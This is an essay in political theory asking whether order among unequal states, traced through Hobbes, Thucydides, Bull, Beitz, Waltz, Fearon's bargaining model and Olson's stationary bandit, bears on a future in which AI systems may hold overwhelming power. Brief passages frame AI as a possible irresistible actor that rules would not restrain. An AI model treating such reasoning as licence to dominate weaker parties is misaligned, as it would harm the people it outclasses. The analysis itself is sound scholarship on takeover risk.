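# Does order survive when some actors are far stronger than others? Evidence from relations between states

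## What did Hobbes say equal vulnerability does, and why are states the test?

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, and that without a government such equals will fight. Many later writers have drawn a further conclusion from the same premise, that people accept rules because anyone else could hurt them. Relations between states can test this idea, because states have never been equal in the way people are and no government stands above them. Yet many weak states have lasted for generations beside much stronger ones.

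Artificial intelligence has revived the question, because it may give a few states, rulers or AI systems more power than everyone else combined. If actors have reason to accept rules because they are all vulnerable to one another, whoever held that much power would lose that reason.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of a government above the parties, not disorder. Hobbes treated the two as the same. In *De Cive* (1642), his earlier treatise on government, he equated life without rulers with "an Anarchy, or hostile state". Order means a stable pattern in which parties can expect limits on violence, some keeping of promises and some security of possession. By these definitions, anarchy and order can coexist, and whether they do is a question of fact.

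### The argument of *Leviathan*, chapter 13

Hobbes admitted in *Leviathan* that one man is sometimes plainly stronger or quicker than another. He thought the difference too small to matter, because the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger. He also argued, half-jokingly, that people are equal in mind because nearly everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, and contentment is the usual sign that something has been divided equally.

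Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, finds three reasons in Hobbes's chapter why the remaining inequalities do not produce a stable ranking that the weak accept. The stronger remain highly vulnerable to the weaker, people who are weaker in one respect may be stronger in another, and hardly anyone thinks himself inferior.

Hobbes argued that people with equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want. Two people who want the same thing, and cannot both have it, become enemies. A man who plants a field or builds a house must expect others to come in a group and take it, along with his life or liberty, and whoever takes it faces the same danger from the next group. Hobbes called the resulting distrust "diffidence". He thought the reasonable response was to strike first and keep mastering others until no one left was strong enough to be a threat. Even people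 with modest aims have to do this, because some others enjoy conquest for its own sake and will overrun anyone who only defends. Hobbes also named glory as a cause of quarrel, since men fight over a word or a smile that slights them.

The result is a war of everyone against everyone. Hobbes counted as war any period in which people are known to be ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, even if no one is fighting. He compared it to bad weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a single shower. During such a war nobody farms, trades or builds, because nobody can count on keeping what they produce. Only a common power that everyone fears can end this war.

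Game theorists often model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better if both held back, but each finds it too risky to hold back alone. Repeated meetings can make cooperation worthwhile, since each side can punish a betrayal the next time. Hoekstra doubts that repetition would lead Hobbes's individuals to cooperate, because their first meeting may well be their last and killing a possible enemy removes a future risk.

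### Two claims about equality

Readers often merge two claims about equality. The conflict claim is that equality causes conflict where there is no government. The restraint claim is that equality gives even the strong a reason to accept rules. The worry about AI concerns the restraint claim.

In a passage of *De Cive* on God's right to rule, Hobbes wrote that everyone has by nature a right to everything, including a right to rule over everyone else. He argued that people gave up that right out of mutual fear, because their equal strength brought war and war threatened to destroy mankind. But if one man had been so powerful that all the others together could not resist him, Hobbes wrote, there would have been "no cause why he should part with that Right". He would have kept dominion over the rest, and they would have obeyed because they despaired of resisting.

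In *Leviathan*, the bargain by which people leave the state of nature implicitly assumes that they are equally vulnerable. Hobbes says a man should lay down his right to all things when others do so too, and only as far as he thinks necessary for peace and his own defence. A man whom nobody can threaten does not need the bargain for his defence. Hobbes also thought that promises bind people through fear of the consequences of breaking them, and such a man would have little to fear.

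If equality gives way to an irresistible power, the fighting may well stop, because nobody else has any hope of winning. But nothing in Hobbes's account of mutual fear would then limit what that power does to the people under it.

In *De Cive*, though, the giant lacks Hobbes's reason to accept limits only if he can beat all his neighbours together. A person or a state can be far stronger than each of its neighbours and still have that reason, provided that the neighbours can combine.

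The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the restraint claim its best-known modern form in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He asked which rules any society must have if its members want to survive, and derived the answer from plain facts about people, treating vulnerability and equality as separate facts. If people had shells that made them immune to attack, he argued, one obvious reason for forbidding killing would vanish. Approximate equality means that no individual can dominate the others for long without help, and Hart thought this fact, more than any other, makes a system of mutual forbearance necessary.

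Hart also described what would follow if people were not roughly equal in strength. Punishment would stop working, because the rule-breakers might be stronger than everyone who supported the rules. The weak would submit to the strong on the best terms they could get, in return for protection. If there were several strongmen, each with followers, they would sometimes fight, but the risk of defeat might keep an uneasy peace, and they might accept rules on matters not worth a war. This picture is bleak but still contains some order. However, these strongmen have rivals, and Hart did not say what would restrain one who had none.

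### Sovereigns as gladiators

Hobbes expected readers to object that a war of all against all had never existed. He answered with three examples: peoples in America whom he took to have no government beyond the family, countries in civil war, and the relations between sovereigns. Kings, he wrote, stand toward one another like gladiators, with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on each other. He meant their forts, garrisons and guns on the frontier, and their spies across it. But because sovereigns in this posture "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects", he wrote, it does not lead to the misery that individuals suffer without a government.

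The remark matters because Hobbes himself admits in it that anarchy can be bearable. But it is only one short sentence about the daily lives of subjects, and it does not address whether a weak sovereign can expect to survive next to a strong one.

Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, assembles a fuller explanation from remarks scattered across Hobbes's works. On this reading, states have an "artificial equality", meaning that each consists of a similar number of obedient subjects, so none has an obvious advantage. Natural equality makes individuals attack first, but artificial equality deters attack because a well-ordered state can defend itself and its ruler does not have to conquer to stay alive. Hobbes held that a group is large enough to be safe when its enemy's advantage is not conspicuous enough to tempt him to attack.

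The costs of war also give states a reason to avoid it. Hobbes compared fighting for gain to gambling, which leaves most players poorer, and a state with an empty treasury is more exposed to attack by its neighbours. Some conquests are a burden to hold and safer to lose than to keep. Trade is a less risky way to get foreign goods.

Jaede quotes a late dialogue in which Hobbes allowed that states afraid of each other can stay at peace for a while, but expected an invasion "upon every visible advantage". A strong country has a visible advantage over a weak neighbour, so Hobbes's argument offers small states less comfort than it first seems. On Jaede's reading, then, restraint still depends on equality, but between states rather than persons. The part of the argument that does apply to unequal neighbours is that conquering and holding even a weak people can be more trouble than it is worth.

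Others explain the difference by the nature of states. Course notes on Hobbes from Pomona College credit the philosopher Spinoza with the point that states are harder to surprise than individuals and that nobody can eliminate one at a single stroke. That also weakens Hoekstra's objection to repeated cooperation, since states usually do meet again. The notes add that Canada and the United States face no security dilemma, the situation in which each side's efforts to be safe frighten the other, and attribute their easy peace to the gap in power. The example fits the conflict claim well, since there is no contest without equality, but it leaves open why the United States does not demand more.

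Hart faced the problem too when he asked whether international law counts as law. Payandeh (2010), in *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*, sets out his answer. Individuals have many chances to injure one another, so natural deterrents are not enough and a society needs organised punishment. War is public, may draw in third states, and has an outcome that is hard to predict, so states have reasons to avoid it even without punishment. States are also too unequal for punishment to guarantee that the powerful obey. Hart nonetheless accepted international law as law. Although he based legal obligation within a society on approximate equality, he thus allowed that other deterrents might partly take its place among states.

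### The Athenians at Melos

The opposite view is older than Hobbes. In 416 BC, during the long war between Athens and Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,400 soldiers against Melos, a small island settled by Spartans that had tried to stay neutral. In *The Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides presents the talks before the fighting as a dialogue. He composed the speeches himself, so they are better evidence of an argument than of what was actually said. The Athenians refuse to discuss justice. They say that right is in question only between equals in power, while "the strong do what they can and the weak ...".

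Hobbes knew the passage well, having published a translation of Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* in 1629. In his version, people agree on justice only "when the necessity is equal", and the weak "yield to such conditions as they can get". Sententiae Antiquae's *The Strong and the Weak* (2025), a post on a classics blog, prints the Greek with several English translations, which differ over how passive the weak are. The weak simply suffer in the familiar wording, but in Hobbes's they still bargain, much as Hart's weak submit on the best terms available.

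The Melians appeal to Athens' interests, since the Athenians will accept no other kind of argument. They say that everyone gains if people in danger can appeal to what is fair, and that Athens may need that protection when its own empire falls. They also say that attacking a neutral will turn every other neutral into an enemy, and that Sparta will come to help the Melians because they are its colonists. With each argument, they try to show that Athens is more vulnerable than it looks.

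The Athenians dispute the Melians' arguments one by one. They accept the risk that their empire may one day fall. Neutral states on the mainland do not worry them, but their subjects would see a free island as proof of Athenian weakness. They say Sparta follows its own interest and will not cross a sea that Athens controls. The Athenians would gain by sparing Melos, so they offer to let the Melians keep their land if they become allies and pay tribute.

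Melos refused. It surrendered after a siege that lasted into the winter and some treachery inside the walls. The Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves and sent 500 colonists to live there. Athens later lost the war, and its empire, in 404 BC, which bears out one of the Melian warnings.

### The test, and four grades of survival

If order needs equal vulnerability, there should be no order among unequal states under anarchy. Strong states should attack weak ones whenever there is something to gain, and keep promises to them only while it is convenient. Weak states should hold their land only until a stronger state wants it. Melos fits these predictions, but a single case cannot establish a general pattern. A long record of weak states keeping their land and having their treaties honoured would be evidence against the Athenians' view. It would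 mean either that the restraint claim is false or that something other than equality between two neighbours can also restrain the stronger one.

Hobbes wrote that the weakest can kill the strongest by "confederacy with others", so the threat of alliances may be one reason strong states show restraint. That limits what the test can prove. A strong state usually has to consider other strong states, so its restraint toward a weak neighbour is little evidence of how a power would behave if all the rest together could not resist it. States are also not persons, and the theorists Hedley Bull and Charles Beitz both criticised the "domestic analogy", which infers what states need for peace from what individuals need.

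States, unlike persons, can survive in part, and this affects what the result means. A state's survival has four grades: continued legal existence, intact territory, self-rule, and the safety and welfare of its people. A state can keep one and lose the next, or lose the first three while most of its people go on living. Jaede stresses that for Hobbes the death of a commonwealth is not the extermination of its members. Defeat releases them from their old ruler and leaves them free to submit to the victor, who needs their trust to govern and so has some reason to spare them.

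| Grade of survival | Athens's offer to Melos | What happened to Melos | Conquest as Hobbes generally expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Intact territory | Kept | Lost to colonists | Lost to the victor |
| Self-rule | Reduced, with tribute and a forced alliance | Lost | Lost |
| Safety and welfare of the people | Kept, at the price of tribute | Men killed, women and children enslaved | Most keep life and liberty |

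The answer may differ from grade to grade because the stronger side wants different things in different cases. A ruler who wants tribute can leave the weaker state's borders alone, and one who wants obedience in foreign policy can also leave it formally independent. Counts of state death therefore miss much of what weak states lose. Settlers who want the land may have no use for the people on it, who then lose the protection that comes from a victor needing willing subjects. Hobbes knew that conquest could end this way. He wrote that Cromwell's campaign in Ireland "killed or exterminated a great part of them".

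## Why might states keep order without a world government?

The domestic analogy treats "the need of individual men to stand in awe of a common power" as grounds for thinking that states have the same need. The Australian theorist Hedley Bull gave this definition in *Society and Anarchy in International Relations* (1966), and Suganami takes it as a starting point in *Reflections on the domestic analogy* (1986). The analogy seems to imply that only a world government could end war. On this view, order among states would require something like a single country's courts and police on a world scale.

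States resemble Hobbes's individuals in some ways. They judge their own disputes, and a state that disarms alone takes a serious risk. The philosopher Immanuel Kant accepted this picture in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He called the jurists who thought law already restrained states "miserable comforters", and argued that republics would have to establish peace by agreement.

Hobbes never proposed a world government. Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, suggests that he may not have been inconsistent in this, because people form states partly to resist outsiders, and mankind as a whole has no outside enemy. Bull also points out that a sovereign uses the same armed power to threaten other states and to keep the peace at home. Even if all states agreed to disarm, they would keep forces for internal order, and their neighbours would have to take those forces into account.

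### Are states enough like persons?

Spinoza argued in his *Political Treatise* (1677) that a commonwealth can guard itself in a way that a lone man cannot. A man has to sleep every day, often falls ill in body or mind, and finally grows old, whereas a commonwealth can post guards who take turns. Bull adds the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's point that war is always a series of blows with time to reconsider between them, and that even defeat may be "a passing evil that can be remedied".

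Spinoza argued that a commonwealth is independent only to the extent that it can ward off oppression, and that it is in another's power to the extent that it fears the other or needs its help. A weak state can therefore keep its legal existence but lose much of its self-rule without any fighting.

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel rejected world government because he thought states need one another less than people do. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), he argued that individuals can barely survive without society, but that once enough of them have united under a government, they can meet most of their own needs. He also held that a small republic is as sovereign as the most powerful kingdom, just as a dwarf is as much a man as a giant. This is a domestic analogy, because it reasons from persons to states about rights, although Vattel refused to reason that way about government.

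In a 1939 sentence that opens *All states are equal, but…* (1981), the British historian E.H. Carr wrote that power intrudes so constantly on the dealings of states that any idea of their equality is "meaningless". That is too strong, since a recognised right gives a weak state something to appeal to. But Vattel's equality is of status, while Hobbes's is of capacity. Equal status doesn't give a strong state anything to fear from a weak one, so if it restrains the strong state at all, that state must have a reason other than fear to respect it.

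Bull made the most direct attack on the analogy between states and people in Hobbes's anarchy. That anarchy is intolerable because people are all vulnerable to one another, and equally vulnerable. States are less vulnerable than people, and some are much less vulnerable than others. Great powers are safer than small ones, and islands have at times been safer than countries on a continent. Between the world wars, Canada looked like a "fireproof house", while Belgium and Holland were exposed to attack. Bull called this inequality a basic condition of the order that has developed among states.

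Bull argued that gross inequality between states can help keep order, because the strong can ignore many demands of the weak, so many disputes never lead to a fight. Such an order limits violence, but partly because the weaker side gives up early.

Bull also asked whether nuclear weapons had made states equally vulnerable, since a nuclear war could be the single blow that Clausewitz ruled out. He answered in 1981 that the spread of the weapons had not removed the inequalities. Between the two superpowers, fear of death had led to restraint and to what Hobbes would have called articles of peace, such as arms control and rules for handling crises. This supports the restraint claim, because each superpower accepted limits while the other could destroy it. It does not show whether anything else can produce the same restraint toward a state without nuclear weapons.

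### What Bull's institutions do for a weak state

Bull argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states form a society even though no one governs them. They see that they share some interests and regard certain rules as binding on them all. Five institutions uphold those rules: the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war and the great powers. He used "institution" to mean a settled practice, which may have no building or staff.

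A balance of power exists when no state is strong enough to dictate to the others. Across the whole system it prevents a universal empire, and within a region it can stop the strongest state from absorbing its neighbours. A weak state benefits when each of two rivals would rather see it independent than controlled by the other. But the rivals can also agree to divide it, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did with Poland between 1772 and 1795. They kept the balance among themselves by each taking a share. Bull admitted that the balance must look brutal to a weak state sacrificed for it.

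International law gives a weak state a title to its land that others have publicly accepted. It also defines what counts as a breach, which makes it easier for third parties to agree on who is at fault. Diplomacy lets a weak state bargain, find out what its neighbours intend and look for friends before a crisis comes. A state with few soldiers can easily use both, but neither can stop an army by itself. The Melians argued their case to Athenian envoys, but Athens still conquered them, killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

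Bull thought war helps keep order, although it looks out of place on the list. He thought it depends on rules about who may fight, for what cause and by what means, and that states use it to enforce the law and to stop a would-be conqueror. War can therefore save a weak state as well as destroy it, but it can save the state only if a stronger ally thinks the fight is worthwhile.

The great powers manage their relations with one another to keep crises from becoming general wars, and they use their superior strength to settle matters among the weaker states around them. This gives the weaker states some peace but reduces their control over their own affairs. In Bull's account, great powers hold this role only while other states regard it as legitimate, which gives them a reason to avoid open bullying. They sometimes bully weaker states anyway. *Bull's Political Vision* (2017), an essay in a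 volume reassessing Bull's book, stresses that great powers can undermine world order as well as sustain it.

These protections have also depended on membership. European states long treated peoples they called infidels or barbarians as outside their society, and those peoples could not count on the rules at all.

In his foreword to a later edition of Bull's book, Andrew Hurrell argues that the balance of power remains the most important foundation of Bull's scheme. Without it, and without stable understandings among the major powers, he thinks law and shared values would be "so many castles in the air". Bull's account of international society is therefore weak evidence that rules can restrain a state with no equals.

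### Beitz's four conditions

Charles Beitz, an American political theorist, took the analogy apart in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). Hobbes's argument predicts a war of all against all among states, he said, only if four things are true:

- States are the only actors that matter.
- They have roughly equal power, so that the weakest can defeat the strongest.
- Each can run its internal affairs independently of what the others do in theirs.
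- No state can rely on others to keep rules unless a superior power enforces them.

Beitz thought all four were false. Against the claim that only states matter, he pointed to regional organisations that have helped settle disputes, and to multinational companies and networks of officials that press their governments to cooperate. Hobbes allowed for alliances but expected them to fall apart. Beitz replied that some have lasted long enough to make a difference, though he granted that others seem to make war more likely. Bull gave less weight to ties across borders than to dealings between states, a view that *Bull's Political Vision* considers untenable today.

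Equal power is the condition that states most plainly fail to meet. The philosopher David Gauthier had suggested that nuclear weapons were bringing states closer to equality. Beitz answered that the spread of these weapons would more likely increase the number of nuclear powers while leaving many states without any.

Beitz also distinguished two effects of equality in Hobbes's argument. It prevents any one party from ruling the rest, and it makes it too dangerous for anyone to start behaving well before the others do. The first effect requires only that nobody can dominate everyone else. The second requires real equality, because a strong state can safely take the first step toward better rules. Beitz inferred that strong states may have a duty to take it. This nearly reverses the restraint claim, since here strength makes restraint safer. But being able to show restraint safely does not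 give a state a motive to do so. Athens conquered Melos even though it could easily have left the island alone.

Beitz observed that states are not fully independent. They rely on one another for employment, stable prices and growth, so an attacker may use force and wreck arrangements from which it profits. He thought it overstated to object that states with more at stake abroad have more reasons to fight, because military power often cannot get a trading state what it wants. His argument works best where the dependence is mutual. A small country that sells most of its exports to one large neighbour has much more to lose from a quarrel than the neighbour does, and the neighbour can use this against it.

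Beitz listed postal, health and trade bodies whose members mostly comply with their rules without a world police force. States can also punish a violator with censure, embargoes or exclusion from shared benefits. But in most of these bodies, no state gains anything unless the others cooperate. Land is different, because a strong state can take it and use it without the owner's help. Beitz's list also includes the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. Soviet forces invaded two of its members, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

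Beitz shows that Hobbes's premises do not describe states and that a general war among them does not follow, but he does not show that weak states are safe. He also rejects Vattel's opposite view that states have rights of autonomy just as persons do, arguing that a state's claim to be left alone should depend on how justly it treats its own people.

### Waltz and self-help

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist, thought that order among states needs neither a society nor shared rules. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979) he argued that under anarchy each state must look after itself, because it cannot count on anyone else to do so. States that neglect their defence suffer for it, and others imitate those that do well. As a result, balances of power form even if no state wants one, because the strongest state threatens the others most.

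Waltz also thought that inequality among states helps keep order. A few states that far outrank the rest have the means and the incentive to manage common problems. When many states are nearly equal, each has to watch all the others, and a change of alliance can disrupt the whole system. He considered two great powers safer than several, because two depend less on their allies and are less likely to misjudge each other.

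This seems to support the idea that order can exist without equality, but Waltz had a narrow idea of stability. He meant that the system remains anarchic and that the number of great powers changes little. A system could meet that standard while small states disappeared one after another. Waltz observed that few states die, but he also wrote that weak states work with narrow margins and that one mistake may be fatal.

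Bull thought Waltz had left out states' shared understandings of what counts as aggression or a fair settlement. Waltz's account implies that a weak state can rely on little except its own defences if no rival power cares about it, whereas Bull's implies that its neighbours might still respect its right to its territory. Both men, however, were describing a world with at least two great powers.

### A ruler whom nobody could resist

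Bull noticed that Hobbes gives people no good reason to oppose a conqueror of the whole world, so long as the conqueror protects them. If a new Alexander were close to ruling everyone and other governments could no longer defend their people, those people would seem bound, under Hobbes's theory, to submit. The usual arguments for resisting, such as the balance of power or a nation's right to independence, have no place in the theory.

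Hobbes came close to the problem in his late dialogue on English law. A student asks why the English would be worse off under a foreign conqueror than under a king with absolute power. The philosopher reminds him of the Normans, under whom "it was a shame to be an Englishman". Bull calls this a good answer but says it does not follow from *Leviathan*. It appeals to the standing the English had lost, though they were still alive and, by Hobbes's usual measure, protected.

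The legal scholar David Singh Grewal reports that realists, who explain world politics mainly by the struggle for power, generally consider a world authority or global hegemon infeasible, at least as a permanent condition. If one actor could rule the world permanently, little would remain of the protections described so far. No coalition could balance against it, its commands would be the law, and diplomacy would mean asking it for favours. People would be safe only as far as the ruler wanted or needed them to be.

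A world government would also remove a safeguard that Hobbes's subjects have today. If their sovereign fails them, they can turn to another, which gives rulers some reason to govern tolerably. Under a single world ruler, they would have no other sovereign to turn to. Hobbes would still allow each person the right to defend his own life, but that right would be worth very little against an irresistible power.

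### Can states still serve as evidence about individuals?

The domestic analogy fails partly because states are less equal than Hobbes's individuals. This inequality also makes it possible to use the history of states to test whether order depends on equality.

The comparison between states and individuals also fails because states are hard to destroy. When a weak state survives beside a strong one, this may be because conquest is slow and occupation expensive. A person facing a much stronger one has no such protection, and a person who is killed cannot recover later, whereas a defeated people may. Peace between Canada and the United States is therefore weak evidence of how defenceless individuals would fare.

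The best comparison is with states so small or exposed that a neighbour could overrun them within days. If many of these states have kept their land and self-rule for generations, their own ability to resist attack cannot be the main explanation. Their neighbours must have had little to gain from conquest, or feared how other states would respond. Either condition could in principle also protect individuals who are far weaker than someone else, but the second requires third parties who are still strong enough to deter an attack.

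## Why would the stronger side settle instead of taking everything?

War destroys things that both sides would like to keep. If both can foresee roughly how a war would end, they can agree on that result beforehand and avoid the losses. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), argued that theories of war had mostly overlooked this. Showing that a state could gain by fighting doesn't fully explain why it fights, since it could gain more by reaching the same outcome without a war. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that widely used textbooks have replaced the older approach with this one, and that scholars now treat war as a failure of bargaining.

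The argument doesn't require the two sides to be equal, so it offers a reason for a strong state to settle with a weak one even if neither cares about rules.

### The bargain that both sides prefer to war

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of land. The strong side would win a war with probability p, and the winner takes the whole prize. Whoever wins, the strong side suffers losses worth s and the weak side suffers losses worth w, in the same units as the prize. On average, then, war is worth p − s to the strong side and 1 − p − w to the weak side.

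A peaceful deal gives the strong side a share x and leaves the weak side 1 − x. The strong side prefers the deal to war if x is more than p − s. The weak side prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − w, or x is less than p + w. Any x between p − s and p + w, up to the limit of 1, is therefore better than war for both. Because war harms both sides, this range is never empty, even if the strong side is certain to win.

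In Fearon's example, two players can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both do better under any split that gives each more than $30.

The result depends on three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that one side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side likes gambling, so each values a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Third, the sides can divide the prize finely, or make up the difference with money or concessions on other issues.

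Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize. These relative costs, s, can be large because the war would be bloody or because the winner would gain little. A poor mountain valley may therefore be safe from an army that could easily take it. The measure also covers the burden of holding some conquests, which Hobbes noted.

### How power sets the terms

According to Lake and Wan, power in this model affects who gets more in a settlement but not how likely war is. The strong side, whose chance of winning is p and whose cost of fighting is s, will refuse any deal that gives it less than p − s. The weak side can therefore keep at most 1 − p + s, which is its own chance of winning plus the strong side's cost of fighting.

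If the strong side has a 90% chance of winning and war would cost it 5% of the prize, the weak side can keep at most 0.15. If the strong side's chance rises to 99% and its cost falls to a tenth of one percent, the most the weak side can keep is 0.011. A deal that both prefer to war still exists, but it leaves the weak side with almost nothing. Changing one number at a time separates the effect of better odds from the effect of cheaper war:

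| Strong side's chance of winning (p) | Strong side's cost of war (s) | Least it will accept | Most the weak side can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.101 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.011 |

In the third row, the weak side has one chance in a hundred of winning, yet it can keep up to 6% of the prize. Nearly all of that comes from its ability to inflict losses on the strong side. So even a state that cannot win a war can protect something if conquering it would do the strong side enough damage. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes how AI helps cheap unmanned weapons destroy tanks, air defences and ships that cost far more. Such weapons would raise s if weak states used them in defence, but they could also make attack cheaper for strong states. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, thinks such models no longer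 apply when the gap in power is extreme, just as they do not apply to people who step on ant-hills.

The figures in the last column are the most the weak side can get, and it may get much less. In Fearon's simplest version, the strong side seizes a share and the weak side can only accept the loss or fight. If the strong side knows its opponent's costs, it takes p + w, which leaves the weak side just willing to accept. When p is 0.9 and war would cost the weak side 0.04, the weak side ends up with 0.06. If war would cost it 0.1 or more, it expects to gain nothing by fighting, and the strong side can take the whole prize without a war. When p is 0.99, the strong side can do this even if war would cost the weak side only 0.01.

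The model explains why unequal sides might stay at peace, but it does not guarantee the weak side any share. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski made the same point when he wrote that the much stronger side "need not fight at all to get what it wants".

The stronger side got better terms when the United States bought land from American Indian tribes. In *The elasticity of force*, a thesis on treaties between the two, Wood (1992) concludes that the government used its superior military strength to reduce the prices it paid. The two sides bargained, but under the threat of force if talks failed.

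Later the government took land by force. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* summarises a 1994 study by Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, who found that treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, after which warfare became the usual way to settle disputes. According to an article on the study in The American Conservative, they reasoned that disputes are more likely to turn violent when fighting brings smaller losses, perhaps because one side has better weapons. Fearon's model supports only part of this. Smaller losses for the strong side worsen the weak side's terms and narrow the range of possible deals, but some deal always remains. A war therefore starts only if something also keeps the two sides from reaching a deal.

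### Why the bargain sometimes fails

Fearon treats private information as one of the two main causes of war between rational states. Each side knows more about its own forces and willingness to fight than the other does. Each also has a reason to bluff, because looking stronger or more determined brings better terms. The other side knows this and discounts what it hears.

In 1904, Russian leaders and most European observers were nearly certain that Russia could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. It could not prove this to the Russians without giving away its plans, and they had no reason to believe a boast. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, and Japan attacked and won.

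A strong side that is unsure how much its opponent will bear can demand more only by accepting a greater risk of war. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* puts this trade-off at the centre of coercive diplomacy. Fearon proves that if the strong side's own costs of war are small enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war. A fall in those costs therefore harms the weak side both by lowering the most it can keep and by making the strong side more willing to risk a demand that the weak side may refuse.

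Weak states often refuse a stronger state's demands. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) reports that threats demanding a change in the other side's behaviour have historically succeeded only 35% of the time. One reason is that giving in once may invite further demands. Fearon suggests that a small state may fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subdue, and names Finland against the Soviet Union as a possible case. *Goliath's Curse* argues that a strong challenger could allow for this by demanding less or offering something in return, but that its military strength makes it harder to know how much it must concede.

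A weak state can reject a threat and still fare badly. The introduction to *Coercion, Survival, and War* argues that states reject demands to give up their homeland or control of their own foreign policy. In March 2003 Saddam Hussein rejected President George W. Bush's demand that he leave Iraq, and American forces invaded days later. A ruler ordered to give up everything can save little by complying. The model's prediction that a very weak side will surrender the whole prize is therefore least reliable when the prize is the state itself.

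Scholars disagree about whether a wider gap in power makes war more likely. As the weak side gets weaker, it will accept worse terms, but the strong side will also demand more. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, weighs these two effects with a model in which the sides exchange offers until they agree or one attacks. With full information, they never fight. When each is unsure how willing the other is to fight, the risk depends on the mismatch between what each side already has and what it could expect to win by force. If the mismatch is small, neither side would gain enough from war to justify fighting. As the mismatch grows, war generally becomes more likely.

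On this account, a weak state can live safely beside a much stronger one if it has little that others want, but rich oil fields would put it in more danger. The account also implies that power can affect the likelihood of war, contrary to Lake and Wan's general statement. Among the statistical studies that Powell reviewed, some found that equal power was more peaceful, some found that unequal power was, and others found no relation.

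Some prizes are hard to divide, and this can lead to war. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold. Fearon gives this cause less weight, because states can usually pay one another or trade concessions, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. He grants that nationalism has made land harder to trade, but he attributes this to domestic politics rather than to the nature of land. His second main cause of war is that when power is shifting, one side cannot trust the other to keep a deal later. This problem does not depend on how large the gap in power is today.

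### When the weak side is worth more intact

Besides avoiding losses from fighting, the stronger side may hold back because the weaker side produces something it wants. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, gives an example from China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his subjects heavily, but he also suppressed bandits and defeated the army of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them every year and the bandits soon moved on.

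Olson argues that a "stationary bandit" gains from his victims' future work. They would stop producing if he took everything, so he collects more over time by taking a regular share and keeping other thieves away. He also has a reason to forbid murder, because it leaves him fewer people to tax.

This kind of restraint can last even when the victims cannot hit back, unlike cooperation that rests on the threat of later punishment. Feng's peasants could not have punished him, but he would have lost their taxes if he had ruined them.

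A simple repeated choice shows when such a motive is strong enough. In each period, respecting the weak side earns the strong side v. Seizing the weak side's goods earns S once and then r in every later period. The strong side values a gain in the next period at a fraction d of the same gain now, where d is less than 1. Respect is then worth v/(1 − d) in total, and seizure is worth S + d·r/(1 − d). Respect pays if

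v/(1 − d) ≥ S + d·r/(1 − d).

Suppose a ruler receives 3 each period while he respects the goods (v = 3). If he seizes them, he gets 10 at once (S = 10) and 1 in each later period (r = 1). Seizure therefore gains him 7 now and loses him 2 in every later period. If d is the weight he gives each period relative to the one before it, the losses outweigh the gain only when d is above 7/9, or about 0.78. At d = 0.9, respecting the goods is worth 30 in total and seizing them is worth 19, so he leaves them alone. At d = 0.5, the totals are 6 and 11, so he takes them. Olson likewise argues that a ruler who expects a short time in power will confiscate property that a secure ruler would tax.

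If the strong side can replace whatever the weak side contributes, v and r are both 1. Seizure still brings a large immediate gain, but it no longer causes any later loss. Seizure is then better than respect for every value of d below 1, so even a perfectly secure and very patient ruler would seize the goods.

The weak side has the same military strength in both cases, so losing usefulness can matter as much as losing strength. The weak side need not become less productive for this to happen. If v stayed at 3 but a replacement also yielded 3, the result would be the same. The weak side is protected only by what the strong side cannot get without it. Armed resistance instead reduces the net gain from seizure. If resistance cut that gain from 10 to 3, respect would be the better choice in the first case however impatient the ruler was, but in the second case resistance would have to cut the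 gain to 1.

A weaker group that is of no use to a stronger one is in danger only if it has something worth taking. Olson notes that hunter-gatherer bands had little reason to conquer one another or keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough to justify guarding them. Settlers, by contrast, want the land and can work it themselves. This may be another reason, besides cheaper fighting, why settlers on the American frontier turned from buying land to taking it by force.

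Being useful to the stronger side does not ensure good treatment. Olson's ruler, the "stationary bandit", raises taxes until a further increase would reduce his own revenue. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. This motive gives the ruler a reason to protect lives and some property, but no reason to allow self-rule. Olson also assumes that the ruler wants revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Stalin and Mao were stationary bandits too, and did not behave like profit-maximisers.

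### What the models leave out

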